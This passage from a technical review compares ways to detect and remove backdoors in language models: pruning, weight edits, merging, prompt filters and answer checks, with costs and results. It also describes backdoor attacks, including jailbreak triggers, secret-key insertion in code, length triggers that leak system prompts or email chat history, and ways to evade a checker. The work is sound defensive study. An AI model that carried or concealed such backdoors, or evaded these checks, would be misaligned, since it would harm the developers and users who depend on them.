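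L = Σ‖M(x with t) − M(x)‖² + λ·Σ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖²

where M is the model under repair and M₀ is a frozen copy of the model as the developer received it. The first sum makes the output with the trigger match the output without it. The second keeps the output for ordinary text where it was, which protects clean utility.

For a BERT model with 110 million parameters, this training took 15 GB of GPU memory and three passes of 5 minutes 32 seconds each, or about 17 minutes. The most thorough search took an average of 24 to 64 minutes per model, depending on the attack, on a machine with eight H800 GPUs. A quicker search took 4 to 9 minutes but found fewer triggers. The thorough search found only 77% to 86% of the whole-word triggers. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is enough because the triggers share a region of the model's output space, so a repair that uses some of them weakens the rest.

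Their results mostly support this. With one type of attack, the ASR on film reviews fell from nearly 100% to 9%, about the same as a clean model's 8% error rate. On offensive social media posts it fell from 100% to 46%, still well above the clean model's 31%. Patronus can also add the triggers to the developer's fine-tuning data with the correct labels, which lowered the ASR on the social media posts to 31%.

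Zhao and colleagues say that anyone who has the resources to fine-tune a model for a task can also carry out this second kind of repair. This is true for memory but may not be for time. Taken literally, their formula uses every training example once without a trigger and once with each trigger, so eight triggers would make the fine-tuning about nine times as long.

The largest model tested was GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, and it was used only to classify text. An 8-billion-parameter model is about 73 times as large as the BERT model. If the time grew in proportion, the 17-minute repair would take about 20 hours, and training all the weights would need far more memory than one ordinary GPU has. More importantly, the search relies on a trigger forcing nearly identical outputs for different texts, so, like BAIT, it might miss a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code.

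### Checking the result

The training step itself takes little compute for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. CROW and the dummy method both finish within ten minutes on one GPU, less time than BAIT needs to scan a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. A developer could run either one on every new checkpoint at little cost.

Checking whether the repair worked is harder. The short run times don't include any test with the real trigger, which only the researchers had. The developer could scan the model again, but BAIT had classified one jailbreak model as clean before any repair. A clean scan after a repair might therefore mean either that the backdoor is gone or that the scan can't detect it.

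Iwahana and colleagues measured the attack success rate of each jailbreak with 99 prompts, which is too few to rule out a backdoor that works occasionally. One that works 3% of the time would fail on all 99 about one time in twenty. Even a rate that low is a risk if the attacker can keep trying.

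## Repair by editing, pruning or merging weights

Further training changes weights throughout a model and removes the backdoor only if some of those changes weaken it. If the backdoor depends on a small part of the model, such as a few hundred neurons or one direction in the space of activations, a developer can change just that part. The edit is simple arithmetic on the weights and needs no backward pass, so it takes little more memory than running the model. Knowing what to edit is the hard part, and for this every method below relies on something the developer must already have or spend resources to obtain.

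### Pruning neurons

A neuron is a single unit in a layer. It combines its inputs using its own list of weights and outputs one number, its activation. Pruning removes neurons or individual weights by setting them to zero. Fine-pruning, an early version for image classifiers, dates from 2018. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as removing the neurons with low activation on clean inputs, then lightly fine-tuning the model. These neurons are removed because a neuron that is barely active on ordinary images may be there to respond to the trigger.

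Pruning inactive neurons suits the backdoors that Zeng and colleagues planted in nearly inactive neurons. It suits backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning data less well, because these can use neurons that the model also uses for ordinary tasks. A neuron that is inactive on a few hundred test prompts may also still be useful, for example for a language that does not appear in those prompts.

Wanda, a later pruning method, was designed to make language models smaller. It gives each weight w the score |w|·|a|, where a is the typical activation that the weight multiplies, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 on an input of 0.01 scores 0.005, so Wanda removes it before a weight of 0.1 on an input of 2, which scores 0.2.

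The pruning method Wanda repairs backdoored models poorly. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tried it on five backdoored models, and the average attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 65% to 30%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model also went from solving 49% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, to solving 2%.

### Pruning only the neurons that react to a trigger

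Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *CSO-LLM*) propose a more selective method called DeCNIP. It deals with jailbreak backdoors and works in four steps:

1. It searches for a three-token trigger, starting from "!!!". Gradients suggest which tokens to swap in, and the search keeps swaps that make the model's output on harmful requests more like its output on harmless ones.
2. It averages each neuron's activation over harmless and harmful requests without a trigger, which gives A_normal, and over harmful requests with the triggers it found, which gives A_trig.
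3. It marks a neuron as critical if both averages are positive and the trigger raises the activation by more than a fixed amount η and a fixed proportion λ. In some parts of the layer, it also marks neurons whose activation changes sign and moves by more than η.
4. It multiplies the weights of the critical neurons by a damping factor α, usually 0.1.

For Llama 2, η was 1 and λ was 0.25. A neuron that goes from 2 to 3.5 meets both conditions. One that goes from 8 to 9.5 also rises by 1.5, but that is only a 19% increase, so DeCNIP leaves it alone.

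The search mostly found garbled strings that didn't resemble the planted triggers but worked about as well. Finding them doesn't prove that the models had backdoors, because the search adapts a technique for jailbreaking ordinary models. But damping the neurons that reacted to these strings also disabled the planted triggers. Across four attacks and five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, their average ASR fell from 65% to 2.5%. The highest remaining ASR was 10%, on Llama 2. On a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average fell from 57% to 7%.

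DeCNIP altered only about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept most of their abilities. Llama 3.1's HumanEval score fell from 49.0% to 47.6%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.89 to 7.24. However, the result depends heavily on α, as these figures for one attack on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model show.

| Damping factor α | ASR | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repair) | 78% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 80% |
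| 0.25 | 42% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 79% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 1% |
| 0 (full removal) | 0.4% | 1% |

Removing these few neurons destroyed the model's ability to code, so the backdoor clearly wasn't their only function. The method works because some levels of damping disable the backdoor but preserve ordinary abilities, and on another model that range could be narrower or absent. The paper gives α as 0.01 in its list of settings but as 0.1 in its text and later results, and a developer who copied the wrong value would ruin the model.

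A developer can at least look for a good α herself by measuring the ASR with the triggers that the search found. The threshold for accepting a found trigger is harder to set. Li and colleagues accepted one only if it worked at least 90% as often as the planted trigger, and a developer can't know how often the planted trigger works.

Li and colleagues give no running time. If the search takes 100 rounds and tests 512 candidates in each, on 50 requests of 50 tokens, it processes 128 million tokens, as many as the single-token scan described earlier. An 8-billion-parameter model would then need about 3.8 hours on one GPU. The later steps take only a few hundred forward passes. The developer needs harmful requests, harmless requests and a classifier that can recognise harmful answers, but she doesn't need the trigger or the original model. She also has to suspect a jailbreak, the only kind of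 backdoor that Li and colleagues tested.

### Removing a direction

A direction is a pattern across all the activations in a layer, so it can involve every neuron a little. Suppose the developer has found a direction r that carries the backdoor, scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. She can replace W with

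W′ = W − r rᵀW

The new matrix can't add anything along r, because rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr)rᵀW = 0.

As an example in two dimensions, let r = (0.6, 0.8), and let W have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). For the input (1, 1), the layer produces (2, 4). The amount along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. The formula gives a matrix with the rows (0.8, −1.44) and (−0.6, 1.08), which turns the same input into (−0.64, 0.48). The amount along r is now 0.6 × (−0.64) + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.

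The edit takes about four operations per weight, or about 32 billion operations for an 8-billion-parameter model. The model uses about as many to process two tokens.

People use this formula to make the "abliterated" models described earlier, with r set to a direction associated with refusing. A repair can accidentally weaken refusals if the backdoor's direction is similar to the refusal direction, because removing the backdoor's direction then removes part of the refusal direction too.

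### NEEDLE and the overlap with refusals

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found this problem in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*. They trained a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters to answer "You are stupid!" when a prompt contained a trigger. To find the backdoor direction b, they took 100 prompts, added the trigger to a copy of each, averaged the activations over the model's responses to each set, and subtracted one average from the other. They then removed the part of the difference that lay along the average for the prompts without the trigger. Removing b from the model reduced the ASR from 100% to 5.5%, but the model's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose by 14 percentage points.

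Comparing b with only the main refusal direction understates the overlap, because refusals also depend on other directions. Across the edited layers, b had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the main direction and 0.40 with a space of four refusal directions. On a Qwen3 model of the same size, the figures were 0.29 and 0.59. Adding directions can only raise the similarity, but a random direction would reach only about 0.04 with four directions in models of this size.

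The team's method, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor direction and protects the four refusal directions. If these are the columns of a matrix R, the edit is

u = b − RRᵀb

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

where ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared entries of u. In the two-dimensional example, let b be the old r and let (1, 0) be the only refusal direction. Then u = (0, 0.8), and W′ has the rows (2, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The input (1, 1) now produces (2, −1.5). The amount along b is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, as before, but the refusal part keeps its original value of 2. The simple edit had turned it into −0.64.

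The protection makes the edit larger. In the example, NEEDLE moves the output by 5.5, compared with 4.4 for the simple edit. The ratio between the two grows with the overlap. At a similarity of 0.86, the highest average that Kim and colleagues measured over the edited layers, NEEDLE's edit is almost twice as large as the simple one.

An edit in one layer also changes what the later layers receive, so the refusal signal can still drift. NEEDLE deals with this by working upwards from layer 12 to layer 34. After editing each layer, it does the following:

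1. It runs a set of saved responses through the partly edited model and measures how far the activations have moved along the refusal directions.
2. It uses ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear formula while keeping its coefficients small, to find a correction to one of the layer's matrices that cancels the drift.
3. It restricts the correction so that it adds nothing along the backdoor direction.

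On the Gemma model, protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful answers from 14.0 to 11.6 percentage points. Protecting four directions reduced it to 6.7 points without the correction and 5.8 with it. The difference between those last two results is about seven of the 749 test requests, so it is weak evidence that the correction helps.

### How NEEDLE compares with training

The main test used six attacks on each model. The target responses were an insult, a refusal to help with harmless requests, and a secret key inserted into code. The trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a sentence stating the year. Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with CROW, clean fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on normal answers to prompts that contained the trigger. They also tested BD-VAX, which trains six pairs of clean and backdoored variants of the suspect model, uses the differences to choose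 which neurons to suppress, and then fine-tunes the model.

Each cell in the table gives the average for Gemma, then for Qwen. A negative number means that benchmark performance improved or harmful answers became rarer.

| Repair | ASR | Benchmark performance lost | Change in harmful answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99%, 99% | | |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69%, 65% | −0.8%, −2.0% | +1.4, −2.4 |
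| Fine-tuning with the trigger | 29%, 30% | −0.7%, −1.9% | +6.0, +3.4 |
| CROW | 5%, 63% | 14.8%, 4.5% | +19.8, +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 38%, 28% | −1.6%, −3.9% | +6.5, +1.4 |
| NEEDLE | 2%, 5% | 0.5%, 0.7% | +4.0, −3.7 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR on both models, and its edits changed the models' ordinary next-token probabilities much less than training did. On Qwen, however, almost all of the fall in harmful answers came from one attack, where the rate dropped by 28.5 points. Backdoors that cause refusals were the hardest to remove, with ASRs of 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen after editing, probably because NEEDLE protects the directions that such backdoors use.

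Trigger-based fine-tuning compares better with NEEDLE than its average ASR suggests. It left an ASR of 1% or less for every insult and refusal backdoor, and NEEDLE did better on only one of those eight models. The fine-tuning average is high because the ASR stayed at 84% to 92% for the code backdoors. For these backdoors, NEEDLE estimated the direction from coding prompts, while the fine-tuning used general instructions. A developer who knew the trigger and suspected a code backdoor would presumably put the trigger into coding examples, and the training might then work much better.

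NEEDLE has a clearer advantage in safety. On the refusal backdoors, fine-tuning with the trigger raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 points for NEEDLE.

NEEDLE also reduced the ASR to 0.5% on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, though only for one attack. Kim and colleagues translated the removed directions into their closest words, which included "stupid" and "idiot" for the insults and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code backdoors. This suggests that the edits removed directions tied to the backdoors. The team didn't test whether later fine-tuning can restore the backdoor, which matters to a developer who plans to adapt the repaired model.

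The paper gives no running time. If NEEDLE runs 300 responses of 300 tokens through the model after each of the 23 edits, this takes less than four minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model at the speed assumed earlier. The developer must also generate and classify these responses, which include 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers.

Finding the trigger takes more computation than the repair itself. NEEDLE requires the developer to know the trigger and where to put it in a prompt, which BAIT can't supply. Microsoft's scanner may find a fixed phrase fairly quickly, but the discrete search in *CSO-LLM* takes about a day even on a small model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their repair can only be as good as the detection step before it.

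### A reusable pattern of backdoor damage

With ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form*, a defender doesn't need to know the trigger. The method relies on Chen and colleagues' observation that different backdoor attacks tend to shift a model's weights in related directions. A defender can therefore plant many backdoors herself, find what the resulting shifts have in common, and remove that pattern from a suspect model.

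The preparation starts from a clean base model. For each combination of a dataset and an attack, the defender makes a backdoored copy and a clean copy with the same settings. The difference between their weights,

v = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

leaves out most of what both copies learned from the normal data. She then averages the differences for each dataset to get a prototype. If three backdoors shift two weights by (3, 1), (3, −2) and (3, 1), the prototype is (3, 0), so the shared shift stays and the individual ones cancel out. Another version uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the differences vary most.

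When a suspect model arrives, ProtoPurify works like this:

1. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and picks the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to the result.
2. It calculates the similarity layer by layer. This is usually low and steady in the early layers and then rises sharply, so ProtoPurify protects the layers before the rise and edits the rest.
3. In each matrix it edits, it splits the suspect's change into simple components: ΔW = Σ λᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ. Each component pairs an input direction bᵢ with an output direction aᵢ, and λᵢ is its strength.
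4. It measures how strongly each component matches the prototype. If the match is unusually strong for that matrix, it reduces λᵢ to (1 − α)λᵢ, where α here sets the strength of the repair.

With α = 0.8, a matching component of strength 5 shrinks to 1. The rest of the change, including any useful skill the supplier added, stays the same.

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPurify on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They report that it reduced the ASR from nearly 100% to below 10%, and in some cases to 1.6%, with less than a 3% drop in clean utility. In each test, they excluded prototypes built from the same dataset. That guards against one kind of overlap, but developers still can't tell from these results how the method would handle a kind of attack that shifts the weights in an unfamiliar way.

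### One-time costs and a shared repair service

Most of ProtoPurify's cost comes before the defender has a suspect model to repair. Suppose a defender combines five datasets with four attacks and fine-tunes two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model for each combination, 40 copies in total. If each copy trains with LoRA on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens, it takes about 18 minutes at the speed assumed earlier. All 40 take 12 hours, or about $33 at the H100 price. Storing 20 full-size weight differences, one per combination, takes 320 GB. The defender would also have to implement the attacks and check that each one works, which probably costs more than the GPU time.

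ProtoPurify needs much less compute to repair each suspect model than to prepare its prototypes. The repair involves no training, only comparisons and matrix decompositions, which should take minutes on one GPU. If the defender repairs 100 models with the same prototypes, the preparation adds about seven minutes to each. BD-VAX can't spread its training time across models this way, because it trains its 12 variants from each suspect model.

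A developer who checks two models a year has little reason to build such a set of prototypes, so Chen and colleagues propose a shared service. A model owner would submit a suspect model, and the operator would repair it before deployment without needing to know the trigger, the target response or the model's intended task. The operator could reuse the prototypes for any model with the same architecture, but would need a new set for each new architecture.

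Under this arrangement, a dishonest or hacked operator could return a model with a new backdoor. The customer should at least compare the returned weights with the ones she sent and check that the early layers haven't changed. She may also be unwilling to hand over a model that contains private business data.

ProtoPurify also needs a clean base model, so, like other comparisons with the original weights, it doesn't suit a backdoor from poisoned pre-training data.

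### Diluting the backdoor by merging models

Two models fine-tuned from the same base can often share their abilities through simple averaging of their weights:

W_merged = (1 − λ)W_suspect + λW_clean

Here λ is the share of the clean model. Researchers usually merge models to combine skills or improve accuracy, but merging can also weaken a backdoor that only one of the models has.

The earlier *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) trained a "conflict model" on a small clean dataset and merged it with the suspect model. It also added evidence against the backdoor's answer to the prompt. Lethe, a comparison method in Chen and colleagues' *Plato's Form*, is similar. It trains a lightweight clean model, merges it with the backdoored one to dilute what that model learned from the attacker, and adds harmless, relevant evidence to prompts.

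Merging weakens a backdoor more if the clean model scores the correct answer above the backdoor's target response than if it scores them equally. Suppose that, on a triggered prompt, the suspect model scores the target response 6 points above the correct answer. A lead of s gives the target a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 99.8% here. Suppose also that scores average in the same way as weights, which is only roughly true. Merging in equal parts with a clean model that scores both responses the same halves the lead to 3, and the probability is still 95%. If the clean model scores the correct answer 6 points higher, the two leads cancel out and the probability is 50%. Raising λ, the clean model's share of the merge, to 0.8 lowers the probability to about 3%, but the merged model then keeps only a fifth of the suspect's other changes, which may include the skill that the developer wanted.

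Merging takes a few operations per weight and, like a weight comparison, can run one matrix at a time without a GPU. Most of the compute goes into training the clean model, for which Lethe needs clean data from the developer's intended task. Starting from a trusted model is safer, because fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data may leave the backdoor in both of the models being merged. Putting evidence in the prompts is a run-time defence and adds tokens to every query.

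### Predicting the repair

Tele-LoRA tries to avoid training the suspect model. Its developers train a separate network, called a generator, on several backdoored models for which they have examples of the bad behaviour and how to correct it. The generator learns to turn a model's activations into a LoRA adapter that corrects the model. To repair a new suspect model, a downstream developer runs forward passes on it, feeds the activations to the generator, and adds the resulting adapter to the model's weights.

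The developer needs enough memory to run the suspect model but not to train it, and she doesn't need to know the backdoor's trigger. Somebody must first build the collection of backdoored models and train the generator, which would be expensive for a single team but reasonable for a model hub. Like ProtoPurify's prototypes, the generator is based only on the backdoors in its collection, so the adapter it produces may be useless against a new kind of attack.

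## Data-level and run-time defences compared with model-level ones

Alternatives to scanning or repairing the weights include filtering the fine-tuning data, checking each prompt, adding text to it, and correcting each answer as the model writes it. Filtering is needed once per dataset, but the other three add work to every query.

### Filtering the training data

A training-data filter looks for examples that would teach the model a trigger. One simple sign is a word that nearly always appears with the same label. Suppose half the film reviews in a dataset are positive, and a certain word appears in 100 reviews, all labelled "positive". If the word had nothing to do with the label, about 50 would be positive, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The actual count of 100 is ten standard deviations above that, so chance can't explain it. The filter would also flag reviews containing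 an ordinary word like "magnificent", so someone still has to read the flagged reviews and check whether the labels fit.

Counting words takes almost no compute, but it works less well for chat data, where the answers have no fixed labels. A more thorough filter runs a trusted model over each example and flags answers to which the model assigns a low probability. Checking 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each with an 8-billion-parameter model takes nine minutes at the speed assumed earlier, a third as long as one pass of full fine-tuning on the same examples.

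Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, so a filter has to catch nearly all of them. In *MetaBackdoor*, where the trigger is the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average attack success rate (ASR) of 91%. A filter that removed 90% of 900 such examples would still leave 90. The examples were ordinary, coherent texts with a wrong label, so a word count would not reveal anything odd. Checking whether each label fits its text might work better, though the study didn't test this.

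Clean examples that contradict the trigger can help a little. *MetaBackdoor* mixed in correctly labelled texts of the trigger length. The ASR of a backdoor tied to one exact length was 97% with 20 of these texts and 78% with 100. A backdoor that responded to any text above a certain length still worked 95% of the time.

Filtering protects only the data the developer adds. If the model arrived with a backdoor, the poisoned examples have already changed the weights, so finding them would not be enough. *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone would then have to retrain the model without them, which can be prohibitively expensive.

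### Checking each prompt

ONION, from 2021, is an early input filter that removes words that look out of place. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. ONION deletes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls. If a review goes from 120 to 60 without the meaningless word "cf", ONION drops "cf" from the prompt before the main model reads it.

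This defence doesn't require access to the suspect model, and a small model such as GPT-2 can compute the perplexities. The amount of computation grows quickly with length, because a text of n words needs about n passes over n words. With the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), checking a 50-word prompt takes slightly less computation than an 8-billion-parameter model needs to read it once. Checking a 500-word prompt takes nearly eight times as much computation as the larger model needs to read it.

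ONION performs poorly on large models. Mo and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters that they had trained to misclassify text. On film reviews, it cut the ASR from 99% to 41% when the trigger was a rare token, but only to 94% when the trigger was a normal sentence. On tweets with the rare token, the ASR rose from 31% to 43%, which they attribute to ONION deleting non-trigger words and leaving broken sentences. In the same test on a third dataset, of questions, accuracy on clean inputs fell from 97% to 72%.

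BEAT doesn't care what the trigger looks like. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, designed it for jailbreak backdoors. It checks whether a user's prompt also weakens the model's refusal of a different harmful request, called the probe:

1. Before deployment, the developer tries ten harmful requests and picks the one to which the model responds most consistently. This is normally a firm refusal.
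2. She has the model start its answer to this probe ten times, stops each attempt after about ten tokens, and saves the results.
3. When a user's prompt arrives, BEAT adds it to the end of the probe and collects ten more openings.
4. A small text-comparison model turns each opening into a list of numbers. BEAT pairs the old openings with the new ones so that the total cosine distance is as small as possible, and blocks the prompt if the average distance is above a threshold.

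An ordinary prompt hardly affects the refusals, but a prompt with the trigger stops the model from refusing, so the new openings look quite different from the saved ones.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on three kinds of trigger in each of three models, including the closed GPT-3.5-turbo, and on five models that other researchers had backdoored. The average ROC-AUC was over 0.99. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, BEAT detected every triggered prompt in the main tests, whereas ONION detected anywhere from none to all of them, depending on the trigger. A sentence-structure trigger was harder to detect than a word trigger, but BEAT still reached a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on it, or 0.97 using three probes.

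A 5% false alarm rate would still annoy a product's users. If they sent 10,000 ordinary prompts a day, BEAT could block up to 500 of those prompts.

Yi and colleagues count BEAT's extra inference as one forward pass per prompt, which slightly understates the computation because the default is ten short samples. Suppose the probe has 20 tokens and the user's prompt has 500. For an 8-billion-parameter model, reading these 520 tokens and writing about 100 takes roughly 10¹³ operations, or 0.07 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. Answering the prompt with 500 tokens takes 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, so BEAT adds about 60%. A developer who uses an online service may pay much more if it charges her for reading the same 520 tokens ten times.

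BEAT's main gap is that it detects only changes in refusals. A backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities into code, or makes the model praise a politician, is unlikely to affect how the model responds to the probe.

### Adding clean examples to each prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Mo and colleagues use this ability to defend against backdoors. They insert a few correctly answered examples, called defensive demonstrations, before each user's text, in the hope that the model follows them instead of the trigger. The developer needs a small set of clean examples but doesn't need to know the trigger or have access to the weights.

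They used five examples for each label. The best version also included a short explanation of each answer, written by ChatGPT. The table gives the ASR for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with and without these explained examples.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Tweets | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 99% → 10% | 31% → 6% | 99% → 12% |
| Fixed sentence | 99% → 53% | 40% → 6% | 100% → 0.2% |
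| Biblical style | 69% → 28% | 76% → 23% | 52% → 0% |
| Sentence structure | 100% → 40% | 91% → 23% | 100% → 0.2% |

These are large reductions for a defence that only changes the prompt, but a backdoor still works at an ASR of 40% or 53%. Translating the film reviews into Chinese and back lowered the ASR slightly more for those two triggers, to 50% for the fixed sentence and 34% for the sentence structure. With the examples, accuracy on clean inputs rose slightly for film reviews but fell by 5 to 9 percentage points on the other two tasks.

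The longer prompts add computation. The questions had six possible labels, so each prompt included 30 examples. If an example takes 40 tokens, that is 1,200 extra tokens before a question that may have only 20. An 8-billion-parameter model would take about 0.13 seconds to process the extra tokens. Explanations add more tokens to the prompt, and to the answer if the model also writes explanations. A developer who always used the same examples could store the model's intermediate values for that part of the prompt and avoid most of the added computation, but the tests used a new random selection for each query.

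### Replacing suspicious tokens in the answer

CleanGen checks the answer instead of the prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen* (a different team from the ones behind *CSO-LLM* and DeCNIP), run a second model next to the suspect one. This reference model may be less capable, and may even have a backdoor of its own, as long as a different attacker planted it. CleanGen repeats these steps until the answer is complete:

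1. The suspect model writes the next four tokens.
2. The reference model reads all four in one forward pass and gives its own probability for each.
3. For each token, CleanGen calculates the suspicion score s = p_suspect / p_reference.
4. If a token has a score of 20 or more, CleanGen deletes it and everything after it, and puts in the reference model's choice.

If the suspect model gives the first token of a malicious link a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the score is 900 and CleanGen replaces the token. CleanGen keeps a token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, because its score is only 3.

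Since p_suspect can't exceed 1, CleanGen never replaces a token to which the reference model assigns a probability above 5%. An attacker might therefore evade CleanGen with a target response in which every token is fairly plausible, such as a common but insecure way of writing a line of code.

The tests covered five backdoors in 7-billion-parameter models. The target responses included biased opinions, an inserted line of code, brand promotion and harmful answers. Without a defence, the backdoors' ASRs ranged from 20% to 77%, and CleanGen cut all of them to 3% or less. MT-Bench scores fell by at most 0.04 points. On ordinary prompts, the reference model supplied fewer than 5% of the tokens.

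Checking four tokens at once keeps the delay small. If q is the share of tokens that CleanGen replaces, and a forward pass takes equally long in both models, checking k tokens at a time multiplies the time per token by

(k + 1)q / (1 − (1 − q)^k)

Each round takes k passes through the suspect model and one through the reference, and the rest of the formula accounts for tokens that CleanGen discards. At q = 0.089, the value that Li and colleagues measured, the formula gives a slowdown of 2.0 times for k = 1, 1.43 for k = 4 and 2.2 for k = 20. The measured slowdowns were a bit lower, at 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93. With k = 4, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take about 13.

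However, the extra computation is greater than the slowdown suggests. The reference model has to process every token, so a reference model of the same size roughly doubles the number of operations. The slowdown is smaller because a GPU reads four tokens together more efficiently than it writes them one by one.

### CROW against CleanGen

Das and colleagues tested a repair, CROW, and a run-time defence, CleanGen, on the same backdoored models. CROW fine-tunes a model so that its activations change smoothly from layer to layer. The backdoors made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model give biased answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. The researchers assumed that the attacker had built the model and could poison any share of the training data, so they varied the poisoned share from 5% to 100%.

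They used five attacks, two in which particular words activated the bias and three in which the topic itself did. Another language model rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the clean model scored 0.13. They measured utility with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which the clean model scored 0.46.

The table gives averages for backdoors meant to make answers negative, excluding runs in which the attacker attached the biased answer to a normal one.

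| Attack | Negativity: none / CROW / CleanGen | MMLU: none / CROW / CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Several trigger words together | 0.21 / 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.44 / 0.40 / 0.46 |
| Trigger words with altered embeddings | 0.22 / 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.38 / 0.45 |
| Topic, with answers written by GPT-4 | 0.37 / 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.40 / 0.46 |
| Topic, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 / 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.43 / 0.32 / 0.47 |
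| Topic, training on preferred answers | 0.29 / 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.36 / 0.29 / 0.46 |

CleanGen reduced the effect of every attack to about the clean model's level. CROW did this for some attacks but failed on the strongest one. In one version of that attack, it raised the negativity of answers about Joe Biden from 0.45 to 0.67. CROW also damaged every group of models. An MMLU score of 0.29 means that a model has lost most of what the test measures, because guessing among the four options gives 0.25.

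Backdoors meant to make the answers more positive had little effect because the clean model was already positive. Applying CROW to these backdoored models sometimes did harm. It raised one model's negativity about abortion from 0.15 to 0.36, so a developer who ran it as a precaution would have introduced a new bias.

The comparison favours CleanGen because its reference model was the clean original, before anyone planted a backdoor. This is probably also why the last group's MMLU score rose from 0.36 to 0.46, since the original could correct the damaged model's answers. A developer who has the clean original could use it instead of the suspect model. CleanGen makes more sense if the suspect model has a skill that the original lacks, but the study measured only general knowledge. If the reference model lacks that skill, CleanGen might replace the words that reflect it.

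CleanGen also needs both models in memory for as long as the product runs, which Das and colleagues describe as doubling the computational overhead. Two 8-billion-parameter models take 32 GB in 16-bit form, which fits on one H100, but two 70-billion-parameter models take 280 GB and need four. A smaller reference model would save memory, but it has to use the same tokens as the suspect model, and Li and colleagues only tested reference models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

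### When the text contains no trigger

Input filters look for suspicious text, but a length trigger works with normal text. One test model in *MetaBackdoor* began revealing its system prompt when the input reached about 64 tokens, and revealed it every time at 67. In another, the growing length of an ordinary conversation triggered an attempt to email the chat history to the attacker. This worked in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those over 700.

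*MetaBackdoor* reports that ONION's strictest setting only reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 90.5%. This reduction was a side effect of ONION shortening the texts from 100 to about 90 tokens on average, which put some of them below the trigger length.

STRIP, an older defence, also succeeded by accident. It mixes each input with 15 random texts and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer, which would suggest a trigger is present. Each random text added about 60 tokens. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, this took the total past the 90-token length that triggers the backdoor, and the answers became almost identical. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored model looked like a clean one. STRIP therefore flagged inputs that were too short to trigger the backdoor on their own. This makes it a bad filter, but it could be useful for testing a model before deployment.

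Fine-tuning on clean data didn't fully remove the backdoor either. The researchers took the model that leaked its system prompt and fine-tuned it on an unrelated task using clean news articles. The leak still worked about 40% of the time, and the model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor. This was the ordinary fine-tuning many downstream developers would do, rather than a repair designed to remove backdoors.

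A developer who thinks of length as a possible trigger can test for it with fairly little compute. The researchers suggest giving the model similar texts of different lengths and looking for sudden changes in behaviour. A thousand prompts averaging 500 tokens, each with a 100-token answer, would take an 8-billion-parameter model about a minute at the speed assumed earlier. The test is less likely to work on backdoors that require one exact length, or a particular word as well as a certain length, and the researchers built both kinds.

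### When a scan is cheaper than a run-time defence

To compare a scan with a second model that processes every answer, let C be the number of operations in the scan, N the number of parameters in the second model, and L the length of an answer in tokens. The two cost the same after

C / (2N × L) answers.

For the single-token scan and a second model with 8 billion parameters, this gives a break-even point of about 256,000 answers of 500 tokens, the same number as for the conversation checks described earlier. If the supplier publishes a new checkpoint every three weeks, that is about 12,000 answers a day. Below that rate, the second model uses less computation than the scans.

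The result depends a lot on which scan is used. By the rough estimate given earlier, Microsoft's scanner might need only three minutes for a model of this size, which is equivalent to about 3,400 answers. The full search for backdoors that lengthen answers, including tuning, takes 52 to 74 hours on one A100, equivalent to 3.5 to 5 million answers at the same assumed speed.

Counting operations leaves out some things that could matter more to the developer:

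- **Memory.** The second model occupies a GPU even when nobody is using the product. If it needs an H100 of its own, that costs about $66 a day at the price quoted earlier, enough for six single-token scans.
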